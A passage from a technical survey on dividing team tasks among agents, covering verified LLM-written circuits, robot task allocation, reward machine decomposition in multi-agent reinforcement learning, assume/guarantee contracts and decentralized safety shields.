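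The researchers also asked for circuits that work for any number of clients. No algorithm can solve this problem in general, or even check every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved an average of 38.3 of 57 such tasks, but the checker could test each circuit only for particular numbers of clients, so the circuits are not guaranteed to work for other numbers.

A check can also mislead if the specification is wrong. In another experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro translated 57 English descriptions into formal specifications and then wrote the circuits. On average, 33.7 circuits satisfied the model's own specification, but the checker confirmed that only 25.7 of these also satisfied the correct, human-written one. So if a language model writes both the global specification and the duties, the duties may pass the check even though the specification states the wrong requirement.

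Each specification describes one circuit that sees all of its inputs, and the clients only supply input signals, so none of the tasks involves several agents with different observations. A similar loop could work for a team, with the model writing one program per agent and the checker testing all the programs together. This check is possible even where distributed synthesis is undecidable, because the programs have finitely many states.

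It would be harder to confirm that a team cannot succeed. Of the 1,392 problems that GPT-5.5 solved at the first attempt, 752 were unrealizable, and a circuit for the environment proved it each time. But for teams with an information fork, no kind of checkable proof can cover every unrealizable specification. If one did, a program could search for working strategies and such proofs in parallel and always find one or the other, which would solve a problem that Pnueli and Rosner proved undecidable.

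### Splitting a mission among robots

Language models already divide missions among robots, and researchers check the results in various ways. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) restrict the model before it proposes anything. They write the mission's rules in LTL and compute an automaton that describes the permitted task orders. A language model then breaks each task into subtasks that respect these orders, and an optimization program assigns the subtasks to robots.

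In a simulated emergency at a chemical plant, 40 robots handled 41 tasks, such as putting out fires and rescuing people, in 11 minutes. The system divided these tasks into 155 subtasks and satisfied all the ordering constraints. In a comparison with more tasks, it completed 96 percent, while the best alternative completed 76 percent. These figures include help from a human operator, who made 140 inputs during the 11 minutes, about one every five seconds, mostly to identify objects and help choose subtasks.

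In *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Khatana, Song and colleagues, 2026), each robot has its own language model, which plans a route without negotiating with the others. A program then converts the plans into timed paths and rejects them if two robots would come too close. It tells one robot's model where and when the conflict would occur. That robot has to give way by finding a new route, while the other keeps its plan.

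The researchers tested this method with two simulated vehicles that had to stay at least 7 m apart and visit two, five or nine places. A single model that planned for both vehicles was faster when there were few places to visit, but the difference shrank as the number grew. Avoiding collisions also became harder with more places. Because the tests used only two vehicles, they do not show whether repeated replanning would settle conflicts in a large team.

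*Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks assignments in the same way. A language model or another planner may propose a task for a robot, but the proposal has no effect until a verifier accepts it. The verifier checks, among other things, that the robot can do the task and has enough energy, that earlier tasks are complete, and that no other robot has reserved the same equipment. If several proposals pass, the system chooses the one with the lowest cost.

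Tang and colleagues prove that accepted proposals preserve every constraint the verifier checks, as long as its information about the robots is not too optimistic. In tests that included a factory with 12 robots, they report fewer invalid and duplicate assignments and fewer conflicts over equipment. The proof does not cover physical safety or guarantee that the mission will be completed. If every proposal fails the check, the system makes no new assignments, so a poor planner can halt the team without violating any constraints.

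## Dividing a team task among reinforcement learners

The robots in these systems can already carry out their assigned tasks, but a reinforcement learning agent has to learn how by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward when it does well, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase that reward.

Agents learn poorly from a single reward for the whole team. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer et al., 2025) describes three robots that must visit several places. If two robots do all the work while the third stands still, all three receive the reward, and the third learns to stand still. Dividing the task avoids this by giving each agent its own duty and a reward for fulfilling it.

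### Three agents and three buttons

Neary, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a task in which agent 1 must reach a goal. Colored regions block the agents' paths, and pressing the button of the same color opens a region. The red button works only if two agents stand on it together. The team has to proceed in this order:

1. Agent 1 presses the yellow button, which lets agent 2 pass.
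2. Agent 2 presses the green button, which lets agent 3 pass.
3. Agents 2 and 3 stand on the red button together, which lets agent 1 pass.
4. Agent 1 walks to the goal.

A reward machine, which is a finite automaton that reads events and outputs rewards, can express this order. Each of its states represents a stage of the task. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The machine for the buttons task has eight states and gives a reward of 1 when it enters the last one. The agents learn a separate policy for each state because the right move from a grid cell can change after someone presses a button.

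Each agent observes only some of the events. To obtain its local machine, Neary and colleagues project the team's machine onto those events:

1. Merge any two states connected by an event that the agent does not observe.
2. If the same observed event leads from one merged state to two different states, merge those two as well. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. Keep the remaining transitions. A merged state is final if it contains a final state of the team's machine.

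Agent 1 does not observe the green button or who is standing on the red one, so the five states between "yellow pressed" and "red pressed" merge into one. The three projections are:

| Agent | Events it observes | Resulting duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow, red, goal | press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal |
| 2 | yellow, green, red, its own steps on and off the red button | wait for yellow, press green, stand on red until it works |
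| 3 | green, red, its own steps on and off the red button | wait for green, stand on red until it works |

### When the local tasks add up

Neary and colleagues test a division by running the local machines side by side. An event that several agents observe must advance all their machines at once or none of them. The division is valid if this combination is bisimilar to the team's machine, meaning their states can be matched so that matched states allow the same events, those events lead to matched states again, and final states match only final states. Under a valid division, a sequence of events completes the team task exactly when the part each agent observes completes that agent's local task. This equivalence is stricter than sufficiency, which requires only that completing all the local tasks completes the team task.

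The condition comes from earlier work on automata, *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (Karimadini and Lin, 2009), which also gives a small example of a division that fails. The task is to do e₁ and then e₂, but only agent 1 observes e₁ and only agent 2 observes e₂. The agents' projections are "do e₁" and "do e₂", which allow e₂ to come first. The buttons division works because each agent observes the event it has to wait for.

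Karimadini and Lin give exact conditions for two agents and, for larger teams, a step-by-step method that may miss some valid divisions. *Communicate only when necessary* (2011) studies how to modify the local tasks when a division fails. Neary and colleagues suggest letting agents observe more events and then repeating the test. A program can run the test in time proportional to the number of events times the total number of states in the two machines.

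Another mistake the paper mentions is leaving the yellow button out of agent 1's events. Agent 1 then has no duty to press it, and agent 2 may wait forever. Comparing the machines does not reveal this mistake, since agent 2's machine still puts yellow before green. The paper's theorem about the agents' actual behavior therefore also requires that the situations of the agents who observe an event determine whether it occurs. The mistake violates this condition because agent 2's position does not determine whether anyone has pressed the yellow button.

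Bisimilarity can also reject a division that would work. Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, describe two agents in a flooding building. Agent 1 must close a pipe (P) and unlock a door (D), in either order. Agent 2, which does not observe P, must wait for D and then start a generator (G), but the team fails if the generator starts before the pipe is closed.

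In the sequence D, G, P, agent 1 sees D, P and agent 2 sees D, G. Both complete their local tasks while the team fails, so the division is invalid. However, a one-way ramp in the building keeps agent 1 from returning to the pipe after unlocking the door, so P can never follow D and this sequence cannot occur.

Corazza and colleagues let an expert state such facts in temporal logic. They compare the machines only on sequences consistent with these facts, and prove that the guarantee still holds if the facts are true. The algorithm also uses the facts to stop a training run once it can no longer earn a reward. In 50 runs of the generator task, training the agents separately took about a tenth as many steps as training one controller for both.

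### Training the agents separately

Once the task is validly divided, Neary and colleagues train each agent alone. Whenever an agent would need its teammates to confirm a shared event, the training program simulates their confirmation with probability 0.3. Each agent thus learns as if its teammates always did their part after some delay.

Let Vᵢ be the probability that agent i completes its local task when the whole team acts together, and V the probability that the team completes its task. For n agents, a valid division guarantees that

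max(0, V₁ + … + Vₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, Vₙ)

If three agents each succeed with probability 0.95, the team succeeds with probability between 0.85 and 0.95. With ten such agents, the lower limit falls to 0.5. The formula takes the individual probabilities as given, and success rates from solo training cannot simply be used for them, because real teammates may fail to do their part.

The tests took place on a 10 × 10 grid, with ten runs per task. When two agents had to meet before going to separate goals, separate training was more than ten times faster than training a central controller. A hierarchical method, in which each agent first chooses a subtask and then the moves for it, did slightly better than separate training. With ten agents, separate training found a successful policy in the allowed time, while the hierarchical method and ordinary independent learning did not. On the buttons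 task, the separately trained team finished 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical one. The researchers did not train a central controller for three agents because it would have needed to store about two billion values.

### Choosing among valid divisions

In this method, a person supplies the team's reward machine and the events that each agent observes. In *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026) derive the machine from a temporal-logic goal and a simplified model of the environment. For the buttons task, the goal is only that the team eventually reaches the goal location. A model checker finds a plan in which each agent acts only on what it observes, and the plan becomes the reward machine. The designer must ensure that some policy can carry out every step of the simplified model in the real environment.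 In their benchmarks, agents learned at least as efficiently with these machines as with existing ones.

In *Automatic Decomposition of Reward Machines for Decentralized Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Smith, Neary and Topcu (2023) automate the choice of events for each agent. As Shah and colleagues describe the method, it searches for valid divisions and favors those that give agents few events and similar numbers of them. A designer can also require or forbid particular assignments, or specify how useful a particular event would be to a particular agent.

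These scores do not depend on what happens in training, so the best-scoring division may suit the environment badly. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, any two of three robots must first meet at headquarters, and then the team must visit a red and a yellow station. Many divisions are valid, but the best one depends on where the robots start. The environment also has a hazardous region that only one robot may enter at a time, and the robots have no information about it in advance.

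Their method, LOTaD, therefore learns which division to use while the agents train:

1. Before training, it generates the ten valid divisions with the best scores for few and evenly spread events.
2. At the start of each training episode, it selects one division and gives each agent its local machine.
3. After the episode, it updates a value for each local task, r₀ + αr₁ + α²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the latest reward for that task, r₁ the one before it, and so on. Since α is less than 1, recent rewards count more.
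4. It averages the values of a division's local tasks and uses the result to select the next division.

Always selecting the division with the highest average would be a mistake early on, when the agents have hardly practiced the others. LOTaD uses a rule called upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for divisions it has rarely tried. In its usual form, the rule selects the division j with the largest

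average valueⱼ + β √(ln t / nⱼ)

where t is the number of episodes so far, nⱼ is the number that used division j, and β sets the amount of exploration. Suppose β is 0.5, division A has a value of 0.6 after 100 episodes, and division B has 0.5 after ten. The totals are about 0.71 for A and 0.84 for B, so the next episode uses B.

All agents share one neural network, which takes the selected division and the agent's progress on its local task as input. What an agent learns under one division can therefore help it under another.

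Even with a valid division of the task, one robot can block another in the hazardous region, which contains both the yellow and red stations. If robot 3 has to visit the yellow station, it has fulfilled its duty when it arrives and has no reason to leave, so robot 2 cannot get to the red station. The earlier methods assume that agents do not get in each other's way. LOTaD instead shows each agent the whole team's progress and adds a small reward for completing the team task. Without the progress information, the robots mostly failed at this task.

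Shah and colleagues tested LOTaD on this task, two button tasks and two kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked. They compared it with the method of Smith and colleagues, which fixes one division before training, and with agents that all received the whole task. LOTaD earned more reward than both in all five environments, averaged over five runs. The comparison favors LOTaD somewhat, because its curves show the best result among its ten divisions. LOTaD performed worse when it had very few or very many divisions to choose from. No theorem guarantees that it finds the best division.

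### Contracts for agents with different abilities

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) avoid searching for a valid division. In their example, a king, a knight and a rook move through a maze roughly as they would in chess, and must press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. On one route, the team must press the yellow plate twice. Only the knight can reach it the first time, by jumping over walls, but the rook must press it the second time. Projection treats both presses as the same event, so an agent that observes one must observe the other.

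Klukas and Neary give every transition of the team's machine its own event. They then build one small machine for each event, with three states: "armed" if the event may be needed later, "active" if it is possible now, and "resolved" if it can no longer be needed. Each machine reads only the events that change its state. In a simplified buttons task with four events, the machines would be:

| Event | Events its machine reads | Duty |
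|---|---|---|
| yellow | yellow | press yellow |
| green | yellow, green | wait for yellow, then press green |
| red | green, red | wait for green, then press red |
| goal | red, goal | wait for red, then go to the goal |

They prove that these machines together reproduce the team's machine. Every unfinished stage of the task has some event that can happen next, and that event's machine is "active" only at that stage. The combined states of the small machines therefore show which stage the team has reached. The theorem holds only if the team can still finish from every state, so it does not cover a machine with a dead end, such as the one for the flooded generator.

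A contract covers one or more events. For each event, it sets a time limit and a required probability of success, and it specifies how to choose the next event. The agent's policy must reach the required probability even from the worst starting situation that earlier events can leave. Contracts for different events can be combined by listing their requirements together. Policies that satisfy the separate contracts also satisfy the combined one, provided the agents can carry out all their assignments. This condition fails if, for example, the knight is assigned to hold down two plates at once.

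Under the worst-case requirement, the guarantee for each step holds whatever happened before it. If four events must happen in a row and each contract guarantees success with probability 0.99, the team succeeds with probability at least 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. This assumes that the team works on one event at a time and that idle agents do not interfere.

The contracts do not name the agents, so an optimization program assigns an agent to each event. It also sets the required probabilities so that they ensure the team's target with as little further training as possible. The agents then train, the algorithm measures their success rates, and the program revises the assignments. In the maze, the king succeeded at its first yellow plate in only 1 percent of tests after 0.94 million training steps. The program switched to another route and later reassigned several plates. After 2.75 million steps,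 every assigned policy succeeded in at least 98 percent of tests, and the team completed the maze in the one run the paper reports.

Klukas and Neary also compared their method with LOTaD and its two baselines on two button tasks and an Overcooked kitchen. Their teams succeeded in all final tests, across five training runs per task. They sometimes took longer to finish a task, because only one subtask is in progress at a time. The table gives median training times from a separate test with three runs:

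| Task | Contracts | LOTaD and its baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents, three buttons | 1.1 s | 10.2–10.8 s |
| Two agents, four buttons | 1.9 s | 14.1–15.7 s |
| Kitchen | 132 s | 1,369–1,447 s |

These times are for a fixed amount of training, not for reaching a given success rate. The contract method also uses simple tables while the others use neural networks, so the contracts may not be the reason for the difference.

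The measured success rates do not prove that the policies satisfy their contracts. The algorithm tests each policy in 128 episodes from sampled starting situations, but the contract concerns the worst starting situation. Klukas and Neary mention Hoeffding's inequality as a way to quantify the uncertainty. At 95 percent confidence, it gives a lower bound of 0.89 on the true average success rate of a policy that passed all 128 tests. Even if that bound held for every starting situation, four such policies run in sequence would guarantee the team a success probability of only about 0.63.

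## Certified obligations enforced as action masks

Klukas and Neary's tests cannot prove that a trained policy keeps its contract. A shield can prevent all violations of safety requirements if its model of the environment is correct. It blocks every action that could lead to a violation, both during and after training. The agent still learns by trial and error, but only from the remaining actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows how to compute shields automatically from temporal-logic specifications. In its experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones.

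### How a shield blocks actions

Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the calculation with a drone that delivers packages between buildings in gusty wind. A designer supplies a model of the possible moves and marks collisions as unsafe. The algorithm then treats the wind as an opponent:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Also mark every state in which, whatever the drone does, the wind could carry it into a dangerous state.
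3. Repeat step 2 until no new states qualify.

The remaining states form the winning region. In each of them, the drone has at least one action that keeps it in the region whatever the wind does, and the shield allows exactly the actions that do this. The calculation has to look ahead because a drone next to a building may have no safe action left. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model.

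A shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions, called an action mask, before each choice or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. In one demonstration, a drone had to avoid a second drone that might do anything. With a mask, it never violated the safety rule and learned its task in a fraction of the time an unshielded drone needed.

Shields mostly enforce safety properties, because there is no particular step at which to intervene for a liveness property. At the crossing, a shield can therefore enforce safe but not cross₁, so the robots have to learn to cross from the reward.

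### One mask for each agent

The simplest shield for a team treats all the agents as one player and filters their joint actions. The agents then have to communicate at every step, because whether one agent's action is safe depends on what the others choose at the same moment. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reduces the size of the problem with factored shields. Each shield monitors one part of the state space, and agents join or leave it at the borders. If a shield classifies an agent's entry as unsafe, the agent has to stay where it is. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents get stuck at these borders because neighboring shields do not share information and block safe moves.

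Agents that cannot communicate need separate masks. Since they choose independently, every combination of allowed actions must be safe. Adalat and colleagues show how this can reduce the team's reward, using two agents who each choose 0 or 1, which at the crossing would mean "wait" or "enter". Only (1,1) is unsafe, and the team earns the most reward from (1,0).

Suppose each mask allows an action only if it is safe against everything the other agent might do. Neither agent may then choose 1, so only (0,0) is left. But if agent 2 has the obligation to always play 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1 again:

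| Rule for the masks | Agent 1 may play | Agent 2 may play | Possible joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against any action by the other agent | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Agent 2 always plays 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |
| Agent 1 always plays 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | (0,0), (0,1) |

A central shield would allow all three safe combinations, but no pair of separate masks can do so without also allowing (1,1).

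Separate masks can be less strict than those in the first row. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) starts from a central shield and divides it. For each situation, the algorithm picks one safe joint action, then tries adding more actions for each agent in turn. It keeps an addition only if all the resulting combinations are safe and every agent can still work out the shield's next state.

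In the two-agent example, the algorithm might start with (0,0). Adding action 1 for agent 1 allows (1,0), which is safe. Adding action 1 for agent 2 as well would allow (1,1), so the algorithm rejects that addition and produces the second row of the table. If it had considered agent 2 first, it would have produced the third row and excluded the best joint action. Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent the "right of way". The choice of agent is arbitrary and does not take the reward into account.

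Separate shields are only slightly more restrictive than a central shield when agents rarely get in each other's way. In a task where two agents had to swap places on a grid, the central shield allowed 23.30 joint actions per state on average, and the separate shields allowed 22.07. No shielded team had a collision. Average returns were similar on most maps, and the largest drop was from 88.4 to 80.3.

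### Contracts in a fixed order

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid computing a central shield. In their main example, cars drive in a line behind a lead car that the team does not control. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 m.

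Only the last car can keep the gap in front of it without relying on the others, although this seems a natural duty to give every car. Any other car that is hit from behind stops and can no longer control its gap. Observing the car behind would not help, because a driver cannot prevent that car from hitting theirs.

The solution is to let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it. This is already the duty of the car behind, so nobody has to take on anything new. In general, Brorholt and colleagues number the agents and let each one rely only on those before it:

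agent i guarantees φᵢ, assuming φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φᵢ₋₁

Agent 1, here the last car, relies on nobody. The contracts therefore contain no circular reliance.

For three cars and a maximum gap of 50 m, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full maximum gap of 200 m, the computation of the central shield was less than 3 percent complete after 12 hours. One car's shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and the same shield works for every car in a line of ten. For a chemical plant with ten agents, where each unit must not overflow or run empty, the shields took less than a second to compute.

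The shields made the cars more cautious. The task is to minimize the sum of the gaps between cars, which was 26,435 for the shielded cars. The best unshielded team, which was penalized for unsafe gaps during training, reduced the sum to 16,854, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing.

A person has to supply the duties and their order. Brorholt and colleagues call finding the duties "an art" and leave automating it to future work.

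### Certifying a whole contract at once

Adalat and colleagues search for the duties automatically and do not need an order. Their algorithm takes a finite model of the environment, a global safety formula Φ and a vocabulary of basic statements for each agent. It proceeds as follows:

1. **Enumerate.** List formulas in each agent's vocabulary up to a fixed depth, and combine them into candidate contracts (φ₁, …, φₙ). Obligations of the form "always" come before those of the form "next".
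2. **Check sufficiency.** Discard a candidate unless φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ implies Φ.
3. **Build automata.** Translate each obligation into a deterministic automaton that reads the events. It enters a bad state, and stays there, as soon as the obligation can no longer hold.
4. **Combine.** Form the combined states x = (s, q₁, …, qₙ), where s is the state of the environment and qᵢ is the state of agent i's automaton.
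5. **Find the winning region.** Start with the set W of all combined states. Remove a state if one of its automata is in a bad state, or if no set of masks keeps the team in W. Repeat until nothing changes.
6. **Certify.** Accept the contract if the initial state is still in the region. For each state in the region, choose one suitable set of masks and give each agent its own.

The fifth step differs from ordinary shielding because the agents must be able to choose independently. Adalat and colleagues call a set of masks a rectangle, R = R¹ × … × Rⁿ, where Rⁱ contains at least one action for agent i. One round of the calculation is

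T(W) = {x : no automaton is in a bad state, and some rectangle R at x keeps the team in W}

where R keeps the team in W if every joint action in R leads only to states in W, whatever the environment does. The winning region is the greatest fixed point of T, which means the largest set W with T(W) = W. If several rectangles are suitable, the algorithm prefers the one that allows the most individual actions.

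In the two-agent example, suppose the state records the last joint action and agent 2's obligation is to always play 0. The first round removes every state in which agent 2 has just played 1, leaving the initial state, (0,0) and (1,0). In each of these, the masks allow agent 1 to play 0 or 1 and agent 2 to play only 0, so the next state is always (0,0) or (1,0). The second round therefore removes nothing, and the contract passes.

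Each agent may assume that all the others keep their obligations, so the reliance can be circular. It is nevertheless sound, because the team never leaves the winning region:

- The initial state is in the region, because the algorithm would otherwise have rejected the contract.
- If the current state is in the region, every joint action that the masks allow leads only to states in the region.
- Every state that the team reaches is therefore in the region, where no automaton is in a bad state. All the obligations hold, and together they imply Φ.

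This is an induction over time steps, like the one for mutual "always" promises. But here no agent depends on another's willingness to cooperate, because the masks remove every action that could break an obligation.

Requiring a separate mask for each agent never removes a state from the winning region, because a rectangle may contain just one joint action. If all the agents acting as one player could keep the obligations from some state, they could also keep them with masks that leave each agent a single action. If both agents in the two-agent example had only the global formula "never (1,1)" as their obligation, the algorithm would still find masks that allow two joint actions, and its tie-breaking rule would decide which two. A stricter obligation is useful mainly because it determines which masks result, and so which agent has the right of way.

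### Holding doors open for a runner

In Adalat and colleagues' Pressure Plate task, two holders and a runner move on a grid with seven rows and four columns. Each holder can open one door by standing on a plate, and the door closes when the holder steps off. The runner has to pass through the doors to reach a goal. The global specification is that the runner must never get trapped behind a door:

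Φ = □((¬Z ∧ (I₀ ∨ A₀)) → B₀) ∧ □((¬Z ∧ (I₁ ∨ A₁)) → B₁)

Z means that the team has reached the goal. For door k, Iₖ means that the runner is in the doorway, Aₖ that it is beyond the door, and Bₖ that it still has a route back. These are the cases for one door:

| Situation | In or beyond the door | Route back | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runner waits in front of the door | no | – | satisfied |
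| The runner goes through and the holder stays | yes | yes | satisfied |
| The runner has gone through and the holder leaves | yes | no | violated |
| The runner is at the goal and the holder leaves | yes | no | satisfied |

If the holders may leave at any time, the runner can guarantee Φ only by staying out of both doorways. The ordinary shield in the experiments enforces this, so the runner is safe but can never cross.

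The certified contract gives the agents these obligations:

- Holder 0: □H₀
- Holder 1: □H₁
- Runner: Φ

Hₖ means that holder k does not leave its plate before the team reaches the goal. The runner's obligation is the global formula. The holders' obligations allow the runner to keep its own while crossing. Once a holder's mask stops it from stepping off the plate, the runner's mask can let the runner enter.

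In the example, a holder can fulfill its duty by standing still, whatever the others do. Only the runner relies on other agents, so the example does not depend on circular reliance. Brorholt and colleagues' ordered contracts could express the same arrangement, with the holders first and the runner last.

The contract also does not account for agents blocking each other. The model computes Bₖ from walls and closed doors alone, so a holder standing in a narrow passage could block the runner's way back without violating Φ.

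### Choosing among certified contracts

A certified contract is safe, but it may still exclude the best behavior. In the two-agent example, "agent 1 always plays 0" passes every check but rules out (1,0). Adalat and colleagues therefore collect all the certified contracts in a library before training, then use the agents' results to choose one.

Choosing a contract is a bandit problem, in which a learner receives a reward only for the option it picks. The selector uses an upper-confidence rule like the one in LOTaD. The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the selector records the average team reward. Each result loses 5 percent of its weight with every later block, because the policies keep improving.

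The team may change contracts only between episodes. A mid-episode change could leave the team in a state outside the new contract's winning region, for example if the runner is already beyond a door that the new contract forbids it to enter. This restriction lets the proof start afresh each episode, so the safety guarantee also covers the learning phase.

Adalat and colleagues prove that if the masks of some contract in the library permit an optimal safe policy, the best policy available through the library is as good as any safe policy. They do not prove that the library contains such a contract or that the selector will settle on it.

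### Measured results

The experiments covered six environments and 15 variants of learning algorithms. Eight variants had no shield, five had an ordinary shield and two used contracts. Each ran three times for a million steps. The table gives the number of contracts that the search considered and certified, and how many of those it kept were stricter than the global formula:

| Environment | Agents | Global specification | Considered | Certified | Stricter |
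|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 | all gaps stay safe | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | 2 | reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland | 2 | no train gets into a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | no attempt to load food fails | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | the runner has a route back | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | 2 | robots yield in the queue | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

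In Car Platoon, Flatland and Level-Based Foraging, teams with contracts earned higher rewards than teams with ordinary separate shields, and came close to the rewards of a central controller with a central shield. In the other three environments, masks that guard against every action by the other agents could not enforce the global specification. Excluding the time to build the library, training with contracts took no longer than training with ordinary shields, for example 0.85 hours compared with 0.92 in Pressure Plate.

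The selector had less choice than the large numbers of certified contracts suggest. Under Adalat and colleagues' definitions, the masks depend only on which behavior the obligations jointly allow. Contracts that are no stricter than the global formula all allow the same behavior, so they produce the same masks. The selector therefore had at most three different sets of masks to choose from in Flatland and two in most of the other environments. It had only one set in RWARE and Pressure Plate.

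The RWARE results also show that the benefit does not always come from new duties. None of the RWARE contracts was stricter than the global formula, yet they produced usable masks where the ordinary shield failed. This is probably because the algorithm looks for any suitable rectangle, while the ordinary shield guards against everything a teammate might do. Melcer and colleagues' algorithm also leaves at least one safe joint action in every situation, provided that a central shield exists and all agents observe the same information. Adalat and colleagues did not compare against it, so their experiments do not show how much derived obligations add to a simple right of way.

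### What the guarantee depends on

The vocabulary already encoded much of the coordination. In RWARE, the statement "robot i yields in the queue" becomes false when an unloaded robot stays in the way of a robot carrying a requested shelf, so the designer had decided who gives way before the search began. Flatland is closer to the crossing. When two trains meet on a single track, the vocabulary contains both "train 1 yields to train 2" and the reverse, so the search can assign the duty to either train, although someone still had to define yielding.

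The search also covered only very short formulas. At the depth limit of two, an obligation can require that a basic statement always holds, but it cannot express the turn-taking rule for Finkbeiner and Passing's robots. The algorithm could find turn-taking only if the designer had supplied a statement such as "robot 1 moves only on its turn". In every environment except RWARE, the number of contracts considered is one more than the researchers' limit, which suggests that the search stopped before trying all the candidates. In Pressure Plate, the limit was a single contract.

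Circular reliance also limits scale. The winning region covers the states of the whole team, so the work of computing it grows exponentially, as it does for a central shield. This removes the main computational advantage of dividing the task. Adalat and colleagues' version of the car task has two controlled cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps up to 20. Brorholt and colleagues compute each shield from one agent's observations, so they could handle nine controlled cars, speeds from −10 to 20 m/s and gaps up to 200 m.

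All these guarantees hold only if the model is accurate. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they arrived at accurate ones. Even for two agents on a grid, their central shield had 71,130 states before they removed the redundant ones. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace the exact model with ranges of transition probabilities. Their shield for a single agent ensures that the specification holds with a required probability even in the worst case within those ranges. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learn shields for teams without a given model or safety specification, in environments where every agent observes everything.

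Finally, each agent must be able to compute its mask from its own observations. Adalat and colleagues state this condition but do not derive it. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026), shields track every situation consistent with an agent's observations and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. A shield fails if no such action exists, which can happen when agents observe little.

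They tested the shields with agents that moved at random among the allowed actions on small grids. Without a shield, two agents on a 4 × 4 grid collided in 73 percent of runs and three agents in 97 percent. With the least restrictive shield there were no collisions, but its success depended on how far the agents could see:

| Agents | Visible distance | Shield failed | All agents reached their targets |
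|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 cells | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 2.2% | 53.3% |

A more cautious shield never failed, but it often stopped the agents from moving, and all of them reached their targets in fewer than 6 percent of runs.

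## Whether people can read the synthesized obligations

Somebody has to read the duties to find out whether they make sense in a real factory. An algorithm can prove that a set of duties implies the global specification, and a shield can enforce a duty that nobody has read, but the specification may be wrong or incomplete.

People may read a duty for different purposes. Suppose robot 2 must yield whenever both robots are at the crossing. A reader may want to:

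- say what the duty permits, for example that robot 2 may stand still even when the crossing is empty;
- see why the robots' duties are sufficient, for example why the robots cannot crash;
- notice that a duty is wrong, for example that robot 2 may wait forever if robot 1 keeps coming back.

Noticing a mistake is probably the hardest, because the reader has to consider everything the duty allows, including behavior that the designer never imagined.

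### One duty in three forms

As an LTL formula, robot 2's duty is

ψ₂ = □((at₁ ∧ at₂) → ○¬go₂)

An automaton can express the same duty with two states, starting in state A:

| State | May robot 2 move? | Next state if both robots are at the crossing | Next state otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | B | A |
| B | no | B | A |

In a sentence, the duty is "Robot 2 gives way to robot 1 at the crossing."

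The formula is exact, but it mentions only the case where both robots are at the crossing, so the reader has to work out that robot 2 may do anything after any other step. The automaton shows this freedom directly, in state A. But it hides the purpose of the rule, because the reader has to follow the transitions to discover that state B means "robot 2 must wait".

The sentence is the easiest to read and the least exact. It omits the step at which robot 2 has to wait. It also fits both the formula and Finkbeiner and Passing's two-state certificate, although only the formula allows robot 2 to stand still while robot 1 is away from the crossing.

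None of the three forms shows that robot 2 might never get across. Whether it gets across depends on robot 1's duty and how soon robot 1 returns.

### The case for small certificates

Finkbeiner and Passing argue that certificates make a synthesized team easier to understand. A certificate contains only what the other agents need to know, so someone examining robot 1 can ignore robot 2's route between the machines. They can also check each robot separately, without following the behavior of the whole team. If the certificates mention only the crossing, the reader can tell that the robots do not depend on each other anywhere else.

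In the robots task, two-state certificates were enough even when the smallest joint solution had 42 states. But Finkbeiner and Passing's experiments measured computing times and sizes, not whether anyone understood the certificates. Leaving understanding untested is common in the field. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal specifications as interpretable. None had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

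Certificates can't help much in cases like the load balancer, where they hide none of an agent's visible behavior. Their form can also make them hard to read. Finkbeiner and Passing call LTL certificates "easily human-readable", but their tool produces transition systems instead.

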